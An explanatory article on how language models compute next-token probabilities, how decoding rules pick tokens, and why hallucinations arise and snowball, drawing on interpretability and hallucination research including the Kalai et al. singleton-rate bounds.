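# Next-token prediction and the missing truth check in language models

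## How a language model scores the next token

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it calculates a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, where tokens are words or pieces of words. It then picks one token, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation on the longer text. This procedure is called autoregressive generation, and ChatGPT and similar assistants use it to produce their replies. These assistants often state facts correctly and sometimes decline a question when they lack the knowledge to answer it, but at other times they state falsehoods in the same even tone.

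Researchers agree on how a language model calculates scores for the next token, but disagree about whether anything inside the model amounts to a check on truth. The calculation is public for many models, and a reader can follow it with one prompt, "The capital of Australia is".

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a separate program with fixed rules, first cuts the prompt into tokens. Short common words usually get one token each, so this prompt comes to about five. Rarer words are split into several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports four for "Colosseum" in one of Meta's Llama models. The pieces don't have to mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann show in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It passes only the pieces' identification numbers to the model, in this case 359, 71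 and 66291.

Each number selects one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers set during training. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on the directions inside such vectors, gives the sizes of two widely studied models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the sizes of a larger model that anyone can download.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per vector | Tokens in the vocabulary |
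|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 50,257 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 128,256 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 2,880 | 201,088 |

### What the layers add

At this stage the vector for "is" contains no information about Australia. A stack of layers adds that information. Most later work describes this arrangement using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a residual stream, a running vector that begins as the embedding. Every layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The stream itself does no processing, and what one layer adds stays in it unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

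A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head gives every position j, up to and including the current position i, a weight a_ij; the weights sum to one. In the formulation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds to position i the vector

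Σ a_ij x_j W_OV (summed over all positions j up to i)

where x_j is the vector at position j and W_OV is a learned matrix that fixes what the head copies and in what form. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. Two more learned matrices turn the vector at i into a "query" and the vector at j into a "key", and position j gets a large weight when the dot product of the two (multiply matching entries, then add up) is large. A head at "is" can therefore put most of its weight on "Australia" and carry over some of what earlier layers have stored there. Heads never take anything from later positions. That makes the last position the only one with access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the prediction of the next token comes from there.

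The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Its first matrix compares the vector with thousands of learned patterns, and each comparison yields a number n_u, the activation of one neuron. Its second matrix holds a learned vector w_u for every neuron. The feed-forward part adds to the stream

Σ n_u w_u (summed over all neurons u)

Ferrando and colleagues report that many researchers interpret this formula as a memory, in which the pattern is the key and w_u is the stored value. In this interpretation, a neuron that responds to Australia and capitals together could add a vector that makes "Canberra" more likely. Newer models vary the design. For example, each feed-forward block in gpt-oss-120b contains 128 alternative networks, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token, so the model uses only about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion weights per token.

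After the last layer, the stream at "is" equals its starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward parts added to it.

### From the final vector to a probability

A normalisation step rescales this sum to a standard size; call the result h. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The raw score of a token w, its logit, is the dot product of h with that token's vector u_w:

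z_w = h · u_w

The logit is high when h points in much the same direction as u_w. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v) (summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary)

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same steps as Softmax(LN(h_L)W_U), where LN is the normalisation, h_L is the final state of the residual stream, and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

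In an invented example where each city name is a single token, "Canberra" has a logit of 12, "Sydney" 10 and "Melbourne" 9, and all other logits are low enough to ignore. Softmax gives the three cities probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The two-point difference between "Canberra" and "Sydney" makes "Canberra" about 7.4 times as probable. Adding 100 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

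Softmax gives the probability of each possible next token, not the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia. "The capital of Australia is" could also continue truthfully with "a", as in "a planned city", and any probability that goes to "a" is taken from "Canberra", even though the fact is just as certain. For "The capital of Atlantis is", softmax still produces probabilities that sum to one, and an admission of ignorance can appear only if the tokens that begin it score well against the names.

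Because the stream is a sum, the logit is also a sum if the normalisation's rescaling is held fixed at its value for the run. Each head and each feed-forward part then contributes its own dot product with u_w, so a researcher can calculate how much one head added to the logit for "Canberra" relative to "Sydney". This method is called direct logit attribution because it leaves out any effect the head had by changing the input to later layers.

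A decoding rule picks a token from the distribution, the program appends it, and the next run begins. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. According to Lincroft and colleagues, each run can use only the trained weights and the text in the prompt. This is still true when a model can search the web. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to call a browsing tool, for example, but the tool's results reach the model as more text, and the model scores the next token with the same formulas.

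### Base models and assistants

The weights get their values in two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust them so that the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss). The resulting base model continues any text it receives in the style of its training text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, then train it further towards replies that human raters prefer. Keller and Eisenmann also describe the later addition of "reasoning" training, in which the model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. All this training can change which token scores highest after "The capital of Australia is", and it can raise the score of "I don't know". It changes the numbers in the matrices but leaves the order of operations and the formulas for logits and softmax the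 same.

### Reading activations and altering them

A model's activations are the vectors and neuron values it computes during a run. Because an ordinary program computes them, researchers can record all of them and also overwrite them mid-run.

The most common tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to use them to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence expresses positive sentiment. The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding to a vector from a middle layer to show which tokens would score highest if the model skipped the remaining layers.

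Patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for this vector. When they put it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Ablation removes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Steering adds a chosen vector to the stream. For example, subtracting enough of a direction that represents positive sentiment makes the model write negative text.

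For questions about truth, it matters whether an experiment only reads a model's activations or also alters them. A successful probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use that property. A flexible enough probe can also do well by exploiting noise. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which Elazar and colleagues erased the information that probes had found and measured the effect on the model. How well a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much the model needed it.

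Interventions also have weaknesses. Zeroing an activation can push a model into a state that no ordinary text produces. Other components also sometimes compensate for a change, as Ferrando and colleagues note, so an ablation with no visible effect is weak evidence that the ablated part did nothing.

### Three meanings of "truth check"

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" to mean an output that appears plausible but is factually incorrect. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) quotes an example from a small model after an experimental round of further training. The answer begins by correctly stating that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but then calls Canberra the country's largest city, places it on the northern coast and gives it a population of over 3 million. Sydney is the largest city, and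 Canberra lies inland in the south-east and has roughly half a million inhabitants. The model produced the true sentence and the false ones by the same kind of calculation, one token at a time.

Whether a truth check would have caught the error depends on what "truth check" means, and people use the phrase for at least three things. The first is an outside comparison, in which some process checks a statement against the world, or against a record of facts such as an encyclopedia, and the result affects the output. The second is a verification step, a dedicated part of the generation procedure that assesses a candidate statement before the user sees it. This step need not consult an outside record; the model could grade its own draft in a second pass. The third is an internal signal that nobody designed. Training might have produced a pattern in the activations that differs between correct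 and incorrect statements and causally affects what the model writes.

Reading the algorithm is enough to show that plain generation has no outside comparison or verification step. The program looks up embeddings, runs the layers, normalises, multiplies by the unembedding matrix, applies softmax and picks a token. It never fetches a fact to compare with the candidate token, and it never withholds a token for being false. The weights probably are, to some extent, a record of facts absorbed from the training text, but the program uses that record to produce the candidate, and no separate operation checks the candidate against it. A company can wrap the model in a larger program that searches the web or has a second model judge the draft, and one then has to read that larger program to see what it checks.

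The formulas don't show whether a model has an internal signal for truth. They are the same whether the matrices hold random numbers or trained values, and what the layers compute depends on those values. Nobody can tell by looking at 116.8 billion numbers whether some combination of them separates true sentences from false ones. Researchers have to find a pattern that tracks correctness, including on subjects not used to find it, and then alter the pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. Even finding the pattern is difficult, because correctness tends to correlate with other properties. Cheang and colleagues argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from its weights, and a model can recall an association that leads to a wrong answer.

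The published disagreement is largely about the internal signal, though the participants do not always separate it from the other meanings. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that "truth or accuracy are not relevant criteria for the responses" of a chatbot and cannot easily become so. He reasons that the program repeatedly determines a very likely next word and appends it, which produces strings recombined statistically from the training texts, and that their meaning cannot matter to the system. He also denies that a model can lie, since lying requires knowledge of the truth. Rehak is right that plain generation includes no outside comparison and no verification step. But his argument does not rule out an internal signal, because describing the procedure does not settle what a network has to compute to find out which words are likely. Keller and Eisenmann make a version of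 this point, arguing that a simple training objective can lead to elaborate internal processing, much as selection for survival and reproduction led to territorial defence and social bonds.

Keller and Eisenmann go further and conclude that the model already determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers. They cite a probe that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler trained in 2024 on the activations of a small Llama model, which could tell true statements from false ones. When the model still answers wrongly, they attribute the error to the later layers and to causes such as biased training data or learned lying. The probe result alone does not establish their conclusion. It shows that an observer can read truth off the middle layers for the kind of statement tested. Patching, ablation and steering are needed to test whether the model uses that information when it answers. By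 Keller and Eisenmann's own account, the signal can be present in the middle layers even when the output contradicts it.

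## How one token is chosen from the probabilities

Softmax gives the program a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but the program can write only one at a time. It chooses that token using a decoding rule, a short algorithm that runs outside the network. The same model can produce different text under different rules.

This example uses an invented model that is less accurate about Australia than the earlier one. After "The capital of Australia is", it gives "Sydney" a logit of 4.6, "Canberra" 4.1, "Melbourne" 2.9 and "a" 2.0, and every other token scores too low to matter. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 54%, 33%, 10% and 4% (the total is 101% because of rounding).

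### The standard decoding rules

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability. It has no settings, and with these numbers it always picks "Sydney".

The main alternative is to draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls ancestral sampling. The computer generates a random number between 0 and 1, then goes down the list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, and picks the token at which the total passes that number. In the example, the total is 0.54 after "Sydney" and 0.86 after "Canberra", so a random number of 0.30 produces "Sydney" and 0.60 produces "Canberra". The model and the prompt are the same in both cases, so only the random number determines whether the user reads a true sentence or a false one.

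Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each keep a small one. Their combined probability is high enough that pure sampling sometimes picks one and disrupts the text. Developers use three adjustments to limit this, often together.

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before softmax:

P_T(w) = exp(z_w / T) / Σ exp(z_v / T) (summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary)

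At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely tokens gain probability, and as T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the probabilities of all others to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one again, and draws one token from them.

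Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens it keeps. It keeps tokens in descending order of probability until their total probability exceeds a threshold p, then rescales those probabilities and draws one token. It keeps fewer tokens after "The capital of Australia is", which has few plausible continuations, than after "She opened the door and saw". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that the number kept tends to range from one to about a thousand.

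The invented model gives these chances under each rule:

| Rule and setting | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 54% | 33% | 10% | 4% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 40% | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 56% | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

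Beam search keeps a fixed number b of partial texts. At each step, it extends each of them with every possible next token, multiplies the probabilities along each text and keeps the b most probable results. When the texts are complete, it returns the most probable one. With b = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

A wider beam helps because greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose the first token is "the" with probability 0.6 or "Canberra" with probability 0.4. After "the", the most probable next token has probability 0.5, while after "Canberra" a full stop has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "the" and produces a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It misses "Canberra" followed by a full stop, which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A beam of two keeps both first tokens and finds the more probable sequence. If "Sydney" replaced "Canberra" with the same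 probabilities, beam search would select the false sentence.

Every rule selects a token using a list of numbers, in some cases a setting (T, k, p or b), and, for the sampling rules, a random number, but no facts about the world. If someone swapped the labels "Sydney" and "Canberra" in the vocabulary file after the network had calculated its scores, each rule would select the same row given the same inputs, and the user would see the other city's name.

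*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has "nonzero true probability". The phrase can mislead, because "true probability" here means probability in real language, the distribution that the model is trained to imitate. People sometimes write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, so "Sydney" has nonzero true probability even though the claim is false.

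### Why a low temperature does not make answers true

Lowering the temperature, which is often recommended for factual questions, makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. The output becomes more repeatable, but accuracy improves only where that token is the right one. In the earlier example, where "Canberra" led with a logit of 12 against 10 and 9, T = 0.5 would raise its chance from 84% to 98%. For the invented model, the same setting cuts the chance of "Canberra" from 33% to 26%, and greedy decoding cuts it to zero.

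Repeatable answers can hide signs that a model is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. Greedy decoding would have given the same date each time. That date could easily have been wrong too, and the user would not have seen the differing answers that suggested a guess.

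A change in the world does not by itself change which token a model chooses. Suppose Australia moved its capital from Canberra to Sydney overnight. Given the same prompt the next morning, the invented model would compute the same logits and again pick "Sydney" under greedy decoding. Its answer, previously false, would now be true. A better model that answers "Canberra" would be wrong until someone retrained it or put the news into its prompt.

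### The probability of a token and the probability of a claim

There are several reasons not to read the 33% for "Canberra" as the model's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital.

As noted earlier with "a planned city", other true wordings take probability away from "Canberra". The probability that the model will state the claim is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete sentences that state it.

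A single token is rarely a complete claim. After "The capital of Australia is", the token "Sydney" looks like a false claim, but the sentence could go on "Sydney, according to a common mistake". The tokens that finish a name often get a probability near 100% regardless of the facts. If a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the second piece may get 99% after the first because few other words fit. That probability reflects spelling and is little evidence that Canberra is the capital.

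Chakrabarti (2026) measured entropy in longer answers in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a single-author preprint on open models. Entropy is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when a few tokens hold most of it. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, entropy jumped at the first unsupported claim in an answer, then fell by half within a single token. Judged by token probabilities alone, the model would appear uncertain where the claim begins and confident in the words that complete it.

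Adding up the probabilities of every wording of a claim would still give only the probability that the model *writes* the claim after a given prompt. After "In the quiz, Tom wrongly answered that the capital of Australia is", a good model should give "Sydney" the highest probability, even though the capital is Canberra. How well such probabilities match how often the claims are true is called calibration, and it depends on training.

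Readers also confuse confidence with correctness when a model writes a percentage in its reply. Lincroft and colleagues tested 61 people without a background in AI after each had used one of two teaching tools. One question quoted a model's reply that it was "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. The right answer was that the 99% is generated text like the rest of the sentence. This question tested whether people could tell a confident model from a correct one, which was among the three lowest-scoring of nine objectives for the 32 people who had used PatchLens. Only two questions covered that objective, and neither involved interpreting next-token percentages, so the study gives only indirect evidence of how lay readers would interpret the 33%.

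### A chosen token stays in the text

Once the rule has picked "Sydney", the program appends it, and the next run continues from "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The text doesn't show that "Canberra" had a similar probability. The vectors at "is" may still contain some information about this, and later positions can use them, but the model now processes "Sydney" as input, just like the user's own words. Plain decoding can add a correction ("Sydney. Sorry, Canberra.") but cannot delete a token. Beam search drops some partial texts before the user sees them, but only because they are less probable.

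A false token can therefore lead to more false text. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains this through learned associations between pieces of text, where a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with further false output.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of this effect, which gave OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was always impossible.

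The researchers chose questions that a model is unlikely to answer correctly in one step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and under standard conjectures in complexity theory, one run through them is not enough computation to test large numbers for primality or trace routes through large networks. Even so, with greedy decoding, the first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.87%.

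After a wrong answer, the models generated false claims that supported it. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, then gave the factorization 13 × 745 (which equals 9,685). Zhang and colleagues asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as wrong, and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers concluded that these errors came from keeping the explanation consistent with the first word of the answer, since the models could get the same point right in isolation.

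The design has weaknesses. All the questions in a set had the same right answer, so a habit of answering "No" to questions about primes would alone push accuracy towards zero. The claims in the follow-up questions were all false, so a habit of answering "No" would inflate the 87% and 67%. The experiment still shows that a model can write a statement in one context and reject it in another, and that missing knowledge alone does not explain every false statement.

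Zhang and colleagues also tried temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9, but errors stayed about as common. They argued, but did not test, that top-k and top-p would not help, because narrowing the choice of tokens can only make an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely. They thought beam search might help, since it could end up selecting a response that does not open with an answer, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question helped far more. It removed all errors on the senator questions and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a snowballed claim, often because of a mistake in an early step.

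These models are old, but newer work has found similar effects. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived, one per turn. The researchers then edited the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They scored each turn only on whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make a later answer count as wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with more than 200 billion weights. Because the researchers controlled the errors, this is good evidence that errors in the text cause further errors, at least in arithmetic.

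Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This does not necessarily mean they detected the errors, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and models without such reasoning also improved when the researchers removed the history.

For factual statements, the newer evidence is less direct. Chakrabarti compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim and how often it followed a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-weight model, and he concludes that unsupported claims snowball faster in bigger models. But the rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29% over the same range. Multiplying each rate by its ratio gives roughly 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the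 larger model made unsupported claims less often in both cases. The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of the earlier claim from the effect of the subject matter. Two neighbouring claims about the same obscure person may both be wrong because the model lacks information about that person.

*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, adding either true or false background to each prompt. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false background than with the true background. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 61.6% to 44.7%. Part of the gap may exist because the true background helped, and models may treat a user's text differently from their own. Even so, it was relatively rare for a model to correct the false statement and also reach the right answer.

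### Must errors compound with length?

Some critics go further and argue that generating text one token at a time dooms long answers. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the argument in 2023. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With a 1% error rate, 100 tokens come out right about 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time.

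The mathematics is sound, but it relies on the assumptions that every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the uniform error rate. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and they argue that grammar and nearby words make the rest almost safe. They therefore split the text into k key tokens, such as the name in a factual claim, and n − k others:

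P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If a text of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are practically free of error, the whole text is correct about 82% of the time. But this result depends on how the number of key tokens grows with the length of the text. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, there are 90 of them, and the text is correct about 40% of the time. The chance of a correct text then still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. That is plausible for an essay that develops one idea but doubtful for a biography that adds a new date in every sentence. They describe their model as a synthesis of other people's findings and have not fitted it to data.

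The snowballing experiments contradict the assumption of independence, since one error makes the next more likely. This doesn't make LeCun's conclusion worse, because the formula gives the chance that a text contains no errors, and snowballing starts only after the first one. Length can make a first error more likely, however. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history was entirely correct, though the largest models had nearly overcome this problem.

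The assumption that errors are never corrected matters most. Plain decoding cannot delete a token, but a model can write that an earlier step was wrong and continue from the corrected version. Suppose each step turns a correct working answer into a wrong one with probability 0.01, and a wrong one into a correct one with probability 0.1. The chance that the current answer is correct then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text becomes. These rates are invented, and real ones vary with the model and task. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, notes that longer reasoning creates more opportunities for both error and correction, and that a fair test has to count both.

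LeCun's formula also has a more hopeful side. Sinha and colleagues keep his assumptions and solve for the number of steps H that a model with accuracy p per step can complete with success rate s:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step is 99% accurate, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the length rises to about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy per step makes the feasible task ten times longer. In a test that asked models to add up as many numbers as possible in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one unrepaired error in 9,800 steps. The task was simple addition with all the numbers supplied, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably a model recalls facts over a long answer. But it shows that writing one token at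 a time does not rule out long correct outputs.

Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that generating one token at a time causes false statements. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, and that a model that always wrote "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. In their account, errors come mainly from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and would still occur if the model produced whole sentences at once.

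## What training rewards, and why false statements can be probable

A model's preference for "Canberra" or "Sydney" comes from training. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts existing text. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities and the text.

### The loss compares the model with its corpus

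At each position in a training text, the program runs the model on the preceding tokens and looks up the probability P(w) that it gave to the token w that comes next in the text. The loss at that position is

loss = −log P(w)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus in many small steps. Each step tends to raise the logit of the token in the text and lower the logit of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the step tends to raise the logit of "Sydney". As Kalai and colleagues point out, pretraining text has no labels that mark statements as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language.

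Suppose a corpus completes the sentence with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time, and the preceding text gives no clue which will follow. If the model gives "Canberra" probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The expected loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The minimum is at exactly q = 0.7, so the best predictor reproduces the 70/30 split. A model that was almost certain of the true answer (q = 0.99) would have more than twice that predictor's loss. With sampling at T = 1, the best predictor names the wrong city in 30% of its answers. If the shares in the corpus were reversed, greedy decoding would produce "Sydney" every time.

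Text usually contains clues to its reliability. An encyclopedia entry rarely gets Australia's capital wrong, while a careless forum post does so more often, and a model can lower its loss by using different probabilities for each. A fact also helps predict many sentences besides the one that states it. A model whose weights link Canberra to the Australian government can better predict where a newly elected senator moves, which city a foreign minister flies to and where Parliament House stands. That association lowers the loss on thousands of sentences, most of which would be harder to predict if the model treated Sydney as the capital. The loss therefore rewards factual knowledge indirectly, to the extent that true statements are common in the corpus and consistent with one another. This explains why a model trained only to predict text can get so many facts right. The same indirect reward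 gives less protection against popular misconceptions, which are also common and often consistent with one another.

Predicting text well also differs from generating it well. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate this with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making an excellent guess. The writer supplies the woman, the restaurant and the day, and the keyboard only has to predict the next word. When a model generates the whole sentence, it has to supply those details too, and almost any combination it picks will be false.

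### Errors from a corpus without errors

According to a theorem by Kalai and colleagues, removing every falsehood from the corpus would not solve the problem. They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors, and assume that every training text is valid. They then define a task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to tell valid strings from errors. Half the strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn at random from E.

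Any language model can serve as this classifier. One calculates the probability that the model would generate a given string and labels the string valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. That threshold is the probability each error would get if a model spread everything it had evenly over the errors. Write err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv for the share of strings that the classifier labels wrongly. Then

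err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V| / |E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small for questions with one right answer and many wrong ones. The term δ measures miscalibration at the threshold 1/|E|. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all strings above that threshold and the share of real text that those strings make up.

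The proof has two cases, one for each kind of classifier mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier rejects a valid string, the model gives that string a probability of 1/|E| or less. When such valid strings make up much of real text, the model must put the missing probability on other strings. Strings above the 1/|E| threshold can absorb at most δ more than their share of real text, and all valid strings below it together hold at most |V| / |E|, so the rest falls on errors.

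The formula can be applied to a single birthday. Suppose the corpus never gives a person's birthday, and the model assigns each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one. Since errors and valid strings each make up half of the task, err_iiv is 1/2. No string lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

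Is-It-Valid is a way of analysing the model's output probabilities, and no such classifier runs when the model generates text. The theorem links two error rates but does not show that the network contains anything like a truth check.

Besides missing facts, a high err_iiv can also result from a model being too weak for the pattern it has to learn. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "was completely out of" because the pronoun that determines the answer is too far back, so it must get at least half of such cases wrong. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the same company's R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

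### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is most useful for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of training examples of that kind.

A corpus might contain ten statements about birthdays, with five giving Einstein's, three giving Marie Curie's, and one for each of two local councillors. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people mentioned only once, here 2/10, or 20%. A method developed by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source would be about somebody new. The councillors could easily have been left out, which suggests that the corpus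 missed many similar people.

The model may have memorised both councillors' dates perfectly. Its errors fall on the people who are missing, and the singletons matter because they show roughly how often such people come up. For N training examples, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms come to about half a percentage point each, so the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. This is the basis for the rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a million examples, the same formula guarantees only about 8% minus δ.

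Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can be very close to the singleton rate, so the lower bound can't be raised by much. The bound applies when users ask about each subject as often as it appears in the corpus. Users should expect more errors if they ask mainly about obscure people, and very few if they ask about Einstein.

### Why training makes δ small

All these bounds subtract δ, so they would mean little if trained models were badly miscalibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect otherwise. Take all the strings above the threshold, multiply their probabilities by a number s, and rescale the whole distribution so that it sums to one again. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the rate at which the loss changes with s is exactly

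p̂(A) − p(A)

where A is the set of strings above the threshold, p̂(A) is the probability that the model gives them and p(A) is their share of real text. The size of this difference is δ.

If a model puts 70% of its probability on strings that make up 60% of real text, δ is 0.1 and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change should end up with a δ near zero. This is a weaker condition than accurate probabilities for every string, because it concerns only average behaviour at one threshold.

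"Calibration" here means agreement with the text the model imitates, not with how often its claims are true. The two are similar only when the text is reliable, as this theorem assumes. In the 70/30 corpus above, a model could match the text perfectly and still assign a false claim a probability of 30%.

Kalai and colleagues stress that the theorem still allows a program to avoid errors. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. It would give "I don't know" far more probability than the phrase has in real text, so its δ would be very large and the bound would not force it to make errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that fit the distribution of language well.

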